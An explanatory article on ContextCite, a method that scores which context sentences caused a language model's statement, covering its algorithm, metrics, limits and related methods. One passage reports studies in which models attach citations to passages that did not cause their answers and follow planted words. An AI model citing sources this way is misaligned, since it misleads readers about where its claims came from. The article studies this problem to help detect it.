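# ContextCite: tracing a language model's statements to the parts of its input that caused them

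## What it means for a response to come from part of the context

ContextCite is a method for finding which parts of a language model's input caused it to write a given statement. Benjamin Cohen-Wang, Harshay Shah, Kristian Georgiev and Aleksander Madry developed it at MIT. They posted the paper in September 2024 and presented it that December at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The method deletes random parts of the input, measures how much the probability of the model's original response changes, and uses a simple statistical model fitted to those measurements to score each part.

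The problem arises whenever a language model answers from documents. A chatbot asked about the news will often search the web first and give the model the articles it finds along with the question. The reader gets a few sentences based on several thousand words and cannot easily tell which of those words mattered. In MIT's *Citation tool offers a new approach to trustworthy AI-generated content* (2024), Cohen-Wang gives the example of someone who asks an assistant how many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) GPT-4o has. The assistant finds an article saying that GPT-4, an older model with a similar name, has 1 trillion parameters, and gives that figure for GPT-4o. A pointer to the sentence about GPT-4 would let the reader see the mistake immediately, without having to search the whole article for it.

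Context attribution, as Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues define it in *ContextCite*, is the task of finding the parts of the context that caused a model to generate a particular statement. The context is the text that the model receives along with the question. A source is a part of the context that can receive a score. It could be a whole document, a paragraph or a single word, but the paper mostly uses sentences. A statement is any continuous stretch of the response that someone wants to trace. In the paper's opening illustration, a person in Boston asks where to see the 2024 solar eclipse, and the context is a document about the eclipse. The statement is that Maine lies on the path of totality, and the source is the sentence that describes the path from Mexico to Texas to Maine.

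### Recomputing the probability of a fixed response

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. Software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. The model can also assign a probability to each token of an existing response, given the context, the query and the response's earlier tokens. The product of these probabilities is p(R | C, Q), the probability of the whole response R given the context C and the query Q. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is 0.36.

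To test whether a response relied on a sentence in the context, one can delete the sentence and recompute the probability of the same response. This measures the effect as a number. If the model generated a new response instead, it might differ in wording or because of random sampling, and someone would have to judge whether it still meant the same thing. ContextCite uses the example of a model that is given a Wikipedia article on cacti and answers that cacti have spines to defend themselves against herbivores. If the model relied on the article's sentence about spines and herbivores, deleting that sentence should make the answer much less probable.

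An ablation is a deletion of this kind, which leaves some sources out of the context. When the context has d sources, an ablation vector v is a list of d ones and zeros, with a one for every source that stays and a zero for every source that goes. ABLATE(C, v) is the text that remains. ContextCite rests on the function

f(v) = p(R | ABLATE(C, v), Q)

which is the probability of the original response when the model sees only the sources that v keeps. With a vector of all ones, f gives the probability under the full context. With all zeros the model has nothing but the question. There are a great many vectors in between. One context in the paper, a Wikipedia article on the climate of Antarctica, has 98 sentences and so about 3 × 10²⁹ possible ablations, each of which would take a run of the model to evaluate. ContextCite has to work from a few dozen.

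To trace one statement that runs from token i to token j of the response, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the probability of those tokens alone:

f(v) = p(rᵢ, …, rⱼ | ABLATE(C, v), Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Here the model's input also includes the unaltered response up to the point where the statement begins. The function therefore measures what the sources add beyond this earlier text. If an earlier sentence has already copied the crucial fact from the context, a later statement that depends on that fact may stay probable no matter which sources are deleted.

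Formally, a context attribution method is any function that takes the d sources and returns a number for each source's importance to the response. This definition does not specify what importance means.

### Causing a statement and supporting it

By 2023 researchers were using the word "attribution" for two different things, which Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named separately in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution means finding sources that support a statement by containing it word for word, paraphrasing it or logically implying it. These sources would be the same whichever model wrote the statement. Contributive attribution means finding sources that led a particular model to produce the statement, so it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the source.

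Worledge and colleagues defined contributive attribution only for training data, comparing the model with one trained without the document in question. In an appendix, they suggested extending the idea to the prompt by asking what the model would have produced if the source had not been in the context. ContextCite takes up that question. The misread article on GPT-4 shows why the answer can differ from the result of a search for support. The sentence about GPT-4 caused the false statement about GPT-4o but does not support it. A corroborative method may well return nothing, since nothing in the article backs the claim, but a contributive method should return the sentence that the model misread.

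Some evidence suggests that showing readers where an error came from is worthwhile. *Where Did That Come From?*, a 2025 paper that extends sentence-level attribution to incorrect and hallucinated content, found that these attributions reduced human annotators' time on long documents by 30%.

The opposite case is a fact that the model learned in training. Suppose a user asks what the capital of Germany is, the context contains a document stating that it is Berlin, and the model answers "Berlin". The document fully supports the answer, but the answer would probably be about as likely without the document, so the document did little to cause it. Its contributive score should be near zero. That score is correct under the definition, although it can look like a failure to a reader who expected a citation.

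The function f(v) also has a limitation that Worledge and colleagues noticed in earlier work on training data. Most of that work measured changes in the model's loss, the negative log-probability of the original output, and loss does not track meaning. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If removing a source would make it answer "at least 3,000 kilometres", the source contributed to the content. If the model would instead answer "3,475,000 metres", the content is the same, but the probability of the original wording may still have fallen a long way. Worledge and colleagues proposed comparing the meanings of the two outputs. ContextCite compares probabilities, so a source that affected only the phrasing can get a high score.

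Chatbots that display their sources usually rely on a model trained or prompted to write a citation next to each statement. Evaluators then check whether the cited passage supports the statement. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) argue that this check covers only half of what readers expect from a citation. ("RAG", retrieval-augmented generation, is the practice of fetching documents for a model to answer from.) They call a citation faithful only if the document was in the context, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then attaches a passage that happens to match. In the Berlin example, a post-rationalized citation to the right document looks identical to a faithful one. With cruder matching, the model might instead cite a document about Berlin's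 night-life.

To see whether this happens, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for answering from retrieved documents. They took short phrases that the model had written with a citation, added each phrase to a document other than the one cited, and asked the question again. Among the new answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when that document was chosen at random, and 57% of the time when it was one the model had identified as relevant but had not cited. The 57% figure applies to altered documents that were especially likely to attract a citation, so it does not measure the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

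*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control run without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of this answer into the plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the plot summary, even though the article on Ledger was still available.

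Across the uncited passages the search had returned, the citation followed the planted words for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cited sentences on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web text. The control rate was zero on all four. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model, using rewards for correct answers, did no better. Khan and Bhuyan concede that a milder reading is possible, because the planted words really are in the doctored passage and a model instructed to answer from the passages may simply be doing so.

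Both experiments show citations changing when they should not, but neither measures how much the answer depends on the cited passage. ContextCite estimates that dependence directly, without asking the model for a citation. If its scores are right, removing the high-scoring sources should make the response much less probable, and anyone with access to the model's probabilities can check this.

### Two ways to grade the scores

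Cohen-Wang and colleagues turn this check into two metrics. The top-k log-probability drop removes the k sources with the highest scores and measures how far the log-probability of the original response falls:

top-k drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | ABLATE(C, v*), Q)

where v* has zeros for the top k sources and ones elsewhere. A larger drop is better.

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests the scores on random ablations v₁, …, vₘ. For each ablation, add up the scores of the sources that remain and call the sum f̂(v), the predicted effect. Then

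LDS = ρ( f(v₁), …, f(vₘ) ; f̂(v₁), …, f̂(vₘ) )

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It equals 1 if the predictions put the ablations in the same order as the measured probabilities, and −1 if they put them in the reverse order. The metric comes from research on tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples.

An invented example shows both at work. The query is when a museum closes on Fridays, and the context has three sources:

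- Hours: "The museum closes at six from Monday to Thursday."
- Friday: "On Fridays it stays open three hours later."
- Café: "The café serves soup."

The model answers "nine o'clock", which requires combining the first two sentences. Suppose an attribution method scores the hours sentence 1, the Friday sentence 3 and the café sentence 2. The café sentence's score is clearly too high.

| Sources kept | v | Measured f(v) | Sum of scores f̂(v) |
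|---|---|---|---|
| All three | (1, 1, 1) | 0.80 | 6 |
| Hours, Friday | (1, 1, 0) | 0.80 | 4 |
| Friday, café | (0, 1, 1) | 0.10 | 5 |
| Hours, café | (1, 0, 1) | 0.04 | 3 |
| Hours | (1, 0, 0) | 0.04 | 1 |
| Café | (0, 0, 1) | 0.02 | 2 |

For k = 1, the metric removes the Friday sentence. The probability falls from 0.80 to 0.04, so the drop, using natural logarithms, is log(0.80/0.04) = log 20, or about 3.00. No other single deletion lowers the probability as much, so the method gets the highest possible score for k = 1. For k = 2, the metric also removes the café sentence, but the probability stays at 0.04 and the drop stays at 3.00. Removing the Friday and hours sentences instead would have lowered the probability to 0.02, a drop of log(0.80/0.02) = log 40, or about 3.69.

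For the LDS, suppose the random sample is (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1). The measured probabilities are 0.80, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.02, and the predicted effects are 4, 5, 3 and 2. The predictions put the first two in the wrong order, so two ranks are off by one and Spearman's formula gives 1 − 6 × (1² + 1²) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8. Swapping the scores of the hours and café sentences would raise the LDS to 1 and the top-2 drop to 3.69.

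The top-k drop measures how well a method finds the few sources that matter most. The order among those k sources and the scores below them do not affect it. The LDS measures how well a method ranks whole combinations of sources, including combinations that lack the most important one. It uses only ranks, so it can compare methods whose scores have different units, such as text similarities and changes in log-probability, but it does not show whether an ablation halved the probability of the response or cut it to a thousandth of its original value.

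Both metrics define influence as the effect of removing text from the context. A method gets no credit for choosing the sentence a human reader would cite if the response is just as probable without it. This suits a contributive method, but it also slightly favors ContextCite, which fits its scores to the results of ablations and is then evaluated on further ablations. Methods that rely on text similarity aren't designed to predict the effects of ablations.

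## How ContextCite computes its scores, and what it takes from data attribution

ContextCite measures f(v) for a small random sample of the possible ablations and fits a surrogate model to the results. The surrogate is a simple function that takes an ablation vector and predicts how probable the response will be. It is linear, so its prediction is the sum of the weights of the sources that remain, and each source's weight is its attribution score.

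### The algorithm

To score the sources behind a response, or behind one statement in it, Cohen-Wang and colleagues take these steps:

1. Split the context into d sources with a standard sentence tokenizer.
2. Draw n ablation vectors at random. Each source stays with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so all 2ᵈ vectors are equally likely.
3. Run the model once for each vector vᵢ to get f(vᵢ), the probability of the original response.
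4. Convert each probability to a logit, yᵢ = log( f(vᵢ) / (1 − f(vᵢ)) ).
5. Fit a linear model to the n pairs (vᵢ, yᵢ) with LASSO, a form of regression that pushes most weights to exactly zero.
6. Use the fitted weights as the scores.

In the paper's experiments, n ranges from 32 to 256. Each run of the model produces a probability for every token of the response, so the same n runs can be used for every statement in it. Only the last three steps need to be repeated for each statement.

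LASSO chooses the weights w and an intercept b that minimize

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − w·vᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where w·vᵢ is the sum of the weights of the sources that vᵢ keeps. (The factor 1/2n follows scikit-learn, the Python library that supplies the LASSO code.) The first term measures how badly the surrogate fits the measurements. The second is a penalty on the total size of the weights, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues always set its strength λ to 0.01. A weight moves away from zero only if this lowers the first term faster than it raises the second, so a source with little effect usually gets a score of exactly 0.

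ContextCite models the logit of the probability because a linear model of the probability itself could predict values below 0 or above 1. If each of two sources raised the probability by 0.6, for example, such a model would predict that both together raise it by 1.2. The logit is 0 at a probability of 0.5, about 4.6 at 0.99 and about −4.6 at 0.01, and it has no upper or lower limit. It also preserves differences between very small probabilities, which matters because a long statement can have a tiny probability even with the full context. A fall from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ would barely affect a regression on probabilities, but it lowers the logit by about 11.5.

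Since p/(1−p) is the odds of the response, a weight is a change in the log-odds. One of the paper's examples comes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Meta's Llama-3-8B was asked to name an artist who had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. It answered Steven Wilson, with the album *Grace for Drowning*. The sentence that describes the album as Wilson's second had the highest score, 1.82. Because e^1.82 is about 6.2, keeping that sentence multiplies the fitted odds by about 6, whatever else is in the context. If the response had a probability of 50% without the sentence, keeping it would raise the probability to 86%. The sentences on the release date and on Wilson's work with King Crimson scored 1.79 and 1.46, so the answer seems to depend on several facts about equally.

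When the same model was given a Wikipedia article and answered that the Australian politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party, the top score was only 0.0391, which multiplies the odds by 1.04. The score may be this low because the model could have named Askin's party without the article, or because the article makes the party clear in so many places that no one sentence is needed.

### Two sentences about Antarctica

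The paper's main example of the surrogate uses only 32 ablations of the 98-sentence article on Antarctica's climate. The query is about the weather in January. Llama-3-8B's response gives a temperature range of −26 °C to −3 °C at McMurdo Station and includes temperatures around 15 °C on the Antarctic Peninsula. The article's sentence about record temperatures on the Peninsula has a weight of 58.1, and its sentence about monthly means at McMurdo has a weight of 33.9. The next highest weight is 3.06, for a sentence on how dry the continent is. Weights can also be negative. The words "Ice shelves" have a weight of −1.71, so the surrogate predicts a lower probability for the response when they are present.

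The answer is partly wrong. The article gives −26 °C as McMurdo's mean for August and −3 °C as its mean for January, but the model combined them into a range for January. The sentence it misread has the second-highest score, as it should under a contributive method.

If one ignores the small weights, the surrogate predicts only four outcomes:

| Peninsula sentence | McMurdo sentence | Predicted logit, relative to removing both |
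|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 92.0 |
| Kept | Removed | 58.1 |
| Removed | Kept | 33.9 |
| Removed | Removed | 0 |

When Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted these predictions against the measured logits for random ablations, the points formed four clusters, one for each row. Removing both sentences lowered the logit by about the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. The linear model depends on effects adding up this way, which was not guaranteed for a language model.

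A weight of 58.1 corresponds to an odds ratio of e^58.1, which is more than 10²⁵. Weights can be this large because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so lowering the log-probability of each of 58 tokens by one unit is enough. Scores are therefore comparable within a response but not between responses of different lengths. For example, the score of 3.06 for the sentence on dryness is negligible here but would have been the highest in the King Crimson example.

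### Why a few dozen ablations can be enough

Thirty-two measurements are normally too few to determine 98 weights. Ordinary least squares, which minimizes the squared error without a penalty, has infinitely many solutions that fit all 32 measurements perfectly, and most of them would predict a 33rd badly. LASSO may do better if only a few sources matter, because it favors solutions in which most weights are zero.

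To see how many sources usually matter, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 1,000 examples each from CNN DailyMail, where the model summarizes a news article, and Natural Questions, where it answers a Google search query from a Wikipedia article. Llama-3-8B wrote the responses. For each sentence of a response, they removed the sources one at a time and counted a source as relevant if removing it changed the sentence's probability by at least a factor of two. The 95th percentile was 11 relevant sources for the summaries and 6 for the answers. The contexts average about 32 and 103 sources respectively, so relevant sources are much sparser in question answering. The test probably undercounts somewhat, because when two sources give the same fact, removing only one can leave the probability nearly unchanged.

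They then fitted surrogates to the same two datasets with LASSO and with least squares, using between 32 and 512 ablations, and measured the surrogates' errors on ablations not used in either fit. LASSO produced an accurate surrogate from far fewer ablations than least squares did, though even the best fits to the summaries were off by several units on the logit scale. Errors of that size are tolerable when the largest weights are 34.3, 19.1 and 18.4, as in one of the paper's sample summaries.

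The number of ablations need not grow in proportion to the length of the context. Suppose exactly one sentence matters, and the response is probable only when that sentence is present. Each random ablation then rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so finding the right sentence takes about seven ablations among 98 sentences and about eight among 196. More generally, Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a known result on sparse regression that O(k log d) ablations are enough if only k of the d sources have any effect. The result applies because ContextCite controls which sources each ablation removes and removes them independently of one another. The bound doubles when k is doubled or d is squared.

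Experiments on particular models and datasets showed that 32 ablations are enough. The bound alone does not give this number, because the O notation leaves out a constant factor, which could be 1 or 50. The bound also assumes that a sparse linear model describes the response reasonably well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried single words as sources, on a reading-comprehension benchmark called DROP, and concluded that words may need more ablations. They suggest that a statement may depend on many individual words, which makes k larger, and that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do, which makes a linear model less suitable.

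### Which ablations should count most

Methods that fit a linear model to the effects of deletions predate ContextCite. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced one, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) to explain the predictions of any classifier. LIME removes random parts of an input, such as words, records the classifier's output each time and fits a sparse linear model to the results. It gives more weight to versions of the input that are close to the original, because it is meant only to describe how the classifier behaves near that input.

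Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe ContextCite as roughly LIME applied to generated text, with equal weight on every ablation. The equal weighting is a substantial change. With 98 sources, each removed with probability one half, an ablation nearly always removes between 35 and 63 sentences. A sample of 32 ablations will therefore contain practically no contexts with just one or two sentences missing, which are the contexts used to measure the top-k log-probability drop. ContextCite estimates each source's effect when about half the context is missing and relies on that effect being similar when the rest is present. In the Antarctica example the effects are additive, so it makes little difference how much of the context is missing when they are measured.

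The best-known alternative weighting comes from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Their method, Kernel SHAP, estimates Shapley values, a way of dividing a joint result among the members of a group that comes from game theory. In the present setting, one would add the sources to an empty context one by one, note how much each changes the output when it arrives, and average over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee showed that a linear regression returns these averages if each ablation vector v has the weight

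π(v) = (d − 1) / ( C(d, |v|) · |v| · (d − |v|) )

where |v| is the number of sources kept and C(d, |v|) is the number of ways to choose that many from d. With 98 sources, the vectors that remove exactly one source have a combined weight of 1. Those that remove exactly 49 have a combined weight of about 0.04, although there are more than 10²⁸ of them. Kernel SHAP thus depends mostly on contexts that are nearly complete or nearly empty. For the full and the empty context the formula is infinite. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, explains that the regression treats these two as constraints which the fitted model must match exactly. It also notes that the result equals the Shapley values only when the regression covers all 2ᵈ vectors, so any practical version is an estimate.

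As *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) points out, different weightings lead to different regression coefficients. The choice of weighting therefore affects what a score means as well as how precisely one can estimate it. Without the penalty and with unlimited ablations, ContextCite's weight for a source would be the average logit over all contexts that include the source, minus the average over all contexts that don't. Game theorists call this difference the Banzhaf value. A Shapley value averages the same kind of difference but gives every context size equal weight, including the very small and very large contexts that coin flips almost never produce.

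Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two weightings on five datasets, using LASSO for both and 32 to 256 runs of the model. ContextCite's equal weighting consistently found sources whose removal lowered the log-probability of the response more, and its lead was largest with few ablations. One plausible reason is that removing a single sentence gives information only about that sentence, while removing half the context gives a little information about every sentence. The top-k drop rewards finding the most damaging deletions, and Shapley values measure something different, so the comparison does not show that ContextCite's scores are better in general.

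### The same regression on training data

The method closest to ContextCite traces a model's predictions to its training examples. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) asked how a classifier's output on one image would change if some examples were missing from its training set. They trained 300,000 classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They recorded how strongly each classifier favored the correct label for the image in question, then fitted a linear model with LASSO, with one weight per training image. Its predictions for new random halves had a correlation above 0.99 with the outputs of classifiers actually trained on them, averaged over repeated training runs.

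This is nearly the same procedure, with training images in place of sentences and a training run in place of a pass through a trained model. Each training run took 17 seconds on one graphics processor. A machine with eight of them could train 40,000 classifiers a day, so the full set took the equivalent of more than a week on that machine. Ilyas and colleagues could use the same classifiers for every image they wanted to explain, much as ContextCite uses the same ablations for every statement in a response. They also found that the penalty was essential, since 300,000 classifiers without it gave worse predictions than 10,000 with the penalty at its best setting.

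Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that datamodels always remove a fixed fraction of the examples, whereas ContextCite flips a coin to decide whether to remove each source. The fitting procedures also differ in the strength of the penalty, which Ilyas and colleagues tuned separately for each image using held-out classifiers, while ContextCite uses 0.01 throughout. Training is partly random, so two classifiers trained on the same images can disagree, and a datamodel describes the average over many such classifiers. ContextCite is applied to a single trained model, whose probability for a fixed response to a fixed input is essentially the same each time. Its errors therefore come from the small number of ablations, the penalty and the assumption of linearity, with almost no measurement noise.

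Fitting datamodels accurately can take tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs, so in *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) looked for a method that needs less computation. To compare methods, they introduced the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well a method predicts the effect of training on a random subset of the data. They call datamodels an "oracle" of sorts because fitting a regression to such subsets is the obvious way to do well on this metric. TRAK needs only a handful of trained models because it uses a mathematical approximation of how each example affects training. ContextCite fits the regression directly, as datamodels do, which is practical for a context because each measurement takes only a pass through the model.

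In between came an application to the insides of a model. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, switched off random sets of components in image classifiers by setting their parameters to zero, and predicted the change in output by adding up one score per component. Here too a measurement is one pass through the model. They used plain least squares with no penalty, which works when there are many more measurements than components. The three methods compare as follows:

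| | Datamodels (CIFAR-10) | Component attribution (smallest model tested) | ContextCite (Antarctica) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that can be missing | 50,000 training images | 2,306 convolutional filters | 98 sentences |
| One measurement | Training a classifier | Running a classifier | Running a language model |
| Number of measurements | 300,000 | 50,000 | 32 |
| Regression | LASSO | Least squares | LASSO |

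ContextCite is the only one of the three with fewer measurements than parts, so it depends the most on sparsity.

Context attribution is most like training data attribution when the context consists of examples. A prompt can include several solved problems before the one the model has to solve, and the model often picks up the task from them. If each solved problem is a source, tracing the answer to these problems is both data attribution and context attribution, and other researchers had used datamodels for this before ContextCite. Choosing the sentences that matter most to a query and discarding the others also resembles choosing the training examples that most help a model on some task.

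The analogy with data attribution fits ordinary prose less well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard using unstructured information in a context as conceptually different from learning from training examples. Deleting one training example leaves the others unchanged, but deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the next one. Data attribution also has no clear counterpart to checking whether a statement is true. A reader can compare a model's statement with the claim in an article's sentence, but a photograph of a frog that influenced a classifier contains no claim to check the prediction against.

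## How accurate the scores are, where they fail and what they cost

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite in 2024 on responses from two small models, Llama-3-8B and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini. They used up to 1,000 examples each from HotpotQA, CNN DailyMail and TyDi QA, a dataset in which the model answers a question from an entire Wikipedia article. Every example had to fit within Llama-3-8B's limit of 8,192 tokens, so the tests don't cover the much longer contexts people now give models.

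For each sentence of a response, they compared ContextCite's scores with those of four simpler methods:

- Leave-one-out removes each source alone and records the drop in the statement's log-probability.
- Average attention uses the model's attention weights, which control how much each earlier token feeds into the processing of the current one. The model computes these weights in many separate units, called heads, in each of its layers. The method averages over all of them and adds up the result for each source.
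- Gradient norm measures how sensitive the log-probability is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a source's tokens.
- Text similarity uses a separate model to compare the meaning of each source with the meaning of the statement.

With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all four on both the top-k drop and the LDS, and more ablations improved it further. No method can beat leave-one-out for k = 1, because leave-one-out deletes each source in turn and picks the one that causes the largest drop. But it takes one run of the model per source, or about 166 runs for the average TyDi QA article, and it can miss sources that matter only in combination. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, so it is not reliable for untested models.

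ContextCite's LDS reached about 0.8. The largest top-5 drops were about 1 for question answering and just under 2 for summaries. These drops are much smaller than the weights of 34.3 and 19.1 in one of the sample summaries, so the charts probably show the drop per token of the statement.

The averages hide a lot of variation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also took 16 random examples from each of three datasets, fitted a surrogate to 256 ablations and compared its predictions with the measured logits. The rank correlations were as follows:

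| Dataset | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN DailyMail | 0.749 | 0.952 | 0.987 |
| TyDi QA | 0.768 | 0.902 | 0.985 |
| Natural Questions | 0.368 | 0.813 | 0.955 |

In the example with a correlation of 0.368, the logit stayed between about −3 and 0 whatever the ablation removed, so the scores had little variation to predict. Low variation doesn't explain the next worst correlation, 0.465, because the logit in that example ranged from about −100 to −65.

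A smaller test on Llama-3-70B used 32 ablations and compared ContextCite only with attention and text similarity. ContextCite beat both on HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail. On the question about King Crimson, ContextCite's three highest scores for this model went to the album's release date (7.96), Wilson's work with the band (5.17) and the sentence that introduces the album (4.88), which are the facts the question asks for.

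ContextCite was less accurate at scoring single words. On DROP, its LDS was only about 0.5, though it still matched or beat the other methods. In one example, Llama-3-8B correctly answered that a football game's third quarter was scoreless. ContextCite gave a score of 14.1 to a word in the phrase "scoreless third quarter", but it also gave 7.09 to a word in "scoreless first quarter", which is irrelevant to the answer.

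### Repeated facts and facts that work together

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to be inaccurate when many sources contain the same information, because the response then changes only if all of them are removed. An idealized calculation shows how far off the scores can be.

Suppose m sources state the same fact, seeing one or more copies raises the logit by E, and nothing else affects the response. Leave-one-out scores every copy 0 because the others remain. With unlimited ablations and no penalty, a linear fit gives each copy its Banzhaf value, which is the average logit with the copy minus the average without it. The logit rises by E whenever a given copy is present, and also when it is absent, unless the other m − 1 copies are absent too, which happens with probability 1/2^(m−1). Each copy therefore gets a weight of E/2^(m−1).

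When the m sources state different facts and the response needs all of them, adding a source helps only if the other m − 1 are already there, which also has a probability of 1/2^(m−1). Each source's weight is again E/2^(m−1), but leave-one-out now gives each source the full E.

| Number of sources | Leave-one-out, any one is enough | Leave-one-out, all are necessary | Linear fit, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
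| 2 | 0 | E | E/2 |
| 3 | 0 | E | E/4 |
| 5 | 0 | E | E/16 |

ContextCite's scores cannot show whether any one of five sentences would have been enough for the model to make a statement or whether it needed all five. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases, but it gives a sentence a score of zero when other sentences repeat the same fact.

When a fact appears in five sources, ContextCite may give none of them credit if it uses few ablations. On average, only one ablation in 32 removes all five copies, and there is a 36% chance that a sample of 32 includes no such ablation. The data used to fit the surrogate then contain no evidence that the fact mattered. With 256 ablations, the chance falls to about 0.03%. Merging the copies into a single source before running the method could also help, but it requires finding them first.

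Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that users check the scores by setting aside a few ablations, fitting the surrogate to the rest, and computing the LDS on the ones set aside. If the LDS is low, users should distrust the scores. In the idealized example, the LDS is about 0.31 with five copies and 0.82 with two, if tied values share their ranks. The check would therefore expose the problem with five copies but might well miss it with two, because 0.82 is about as good as ContextCite's benchmark results. Yet each of the two copies has a score of E/2, even though deleting it from the full context would change nothing. The check tests predictions about contexts with half their sentences missing, so it can't rule out errors about the effect of a single deletion.

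### Other cases in which deletion misleads

ContextCite can miss a source's influence on a statement when that influence comes through an earlier statement, because the model's input includes the response up to that point. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The method may find no source for the age. A user can get around this by selecting both sentences as one statement, or by tracing the first sentence separately.

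Removing a sentence can also change whom a pronoun refers to. Suppose the context reads: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John. One random ablation in eight removes that sentence and keeps the other two, so the context makes a false claim about John instead of merely lacking a fact about Charlie. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that other kinds of ablation might avoid this but did not test any. Their HotpotQA experiments partly guarded against it by keeping a document's title as long as at least one of its sentences remained, which helps the model work out whom a pronoun refers to. Using whole paragraphs as sources would keep more pronouns with the names they refer to, but the scores would be less precise.

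A low score is ambiguous, as with the answer about Robert Askin's party, because the model may have learned the fact in training or the context may repeat it. Running the model once more without any of the context would usually distinguish these cases. If the response stays probable, the model did not need the context, but if it becomes improbable, the context mattered even though the individual scores were low.

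### Cost and access

Most of the compute ContextCite uses goes to running the model on the ablated contexts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that with 32 ablations, attributing a response takes 32 times as much compute as generating it, and they acknowledge that this may be too much for some applications. The runs are independent, so a user with enough hardware can do them all at once. Since the method works on finished responses, an application can also run it only when a reader asks where something came from.

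The method also needs the probability that the model assigns to a fixed response when the context is changed. Anyone who can download the model's weights can compute this, but commercial services don't provide it if they return only text or give probabilities only for text they have just generated.

### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, kept leave-one-out as the definition of influence and looked for faster ways to approximate it. They combined three main shortcuts:

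1. Caching. A language model's internal results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. After deleting the 20th sentence, one can therefore reuse the results for the first 19. In theory this halves the computation, and in practice it made leave-one-out about 1.6 times as fast, with almost identical scores.
2. Grouping. The method first removes whole paragraphs, keeps those with the largest effects and tests single sentences only within them. With ten paragraphs of five sentences each, keeping two paragraphs means ten deletions from the full text and ten from a text one-fifth as long, instead of 50 from the full text.
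3. Proxy models. A small model from the same family computes the probabilities of the large model's response. The small model does not have to be able to write the response itself.

Liu and colleagues tested the assumptions behind the last two on HotpotQA, with Llama-3.1-70B as the large model. The effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one at a time, which also supports ContextCite's assumption that effects add up, at least for that dataset. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter proxy correlated at 0.94 with the large model's own, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter proxy at 0.88. The proxy can also be used to choose which sources the large model scores. When the large model rescored only the ten sources that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest, the list still included 85% of those with unusually large effects on the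 large model.

Together, the shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast, so that attributing a response takes about a thirtieth of the time it took to generate it. Liu and colleagues found that AttriBoT could match ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less compute. But they measured accuracy as agreement with the large model's leave-one-out scores. This favors AttriBoT because, unlike ContextCite, it approximates those scores. The LDS similarly favors ContextCite. A less partial comparison used the sentences that HotpotQA's human annotators had marked as important. In that test, AttriBoT ran 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out, and its average precision, a measure of how near the top the marked sentences rank, was only 10% lower.

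AttriBoT also has the same problem with repetition as leave-one-out. If a paragraph states a fact in two sentences, grouping may correctly identify the paragraph, but the second stage will give both sentences a score near zero.

### Learning which attention heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, revisited attention weights, which had worked for Llama-3-8B but not for Phi-3-mini. They attribute the uneven results to averaging, which treats all attention heads as equally informative even though they do different jobs. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini lists a kicker's field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head, in layer 19, attends strongly to those three numbers in the context, while two others attend mostly to text that seems unrelated.

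Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. The score of a source s is

score(s) = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ · Attnₗₕ(s)

where Attnₗₕ(s) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to all the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the statement. The coefficient θₗₕ can be positive or negative and is the same for every context. If all the coefficients were equal, AT2 would rank sources exactly as average attention does, and this is where its training starts.

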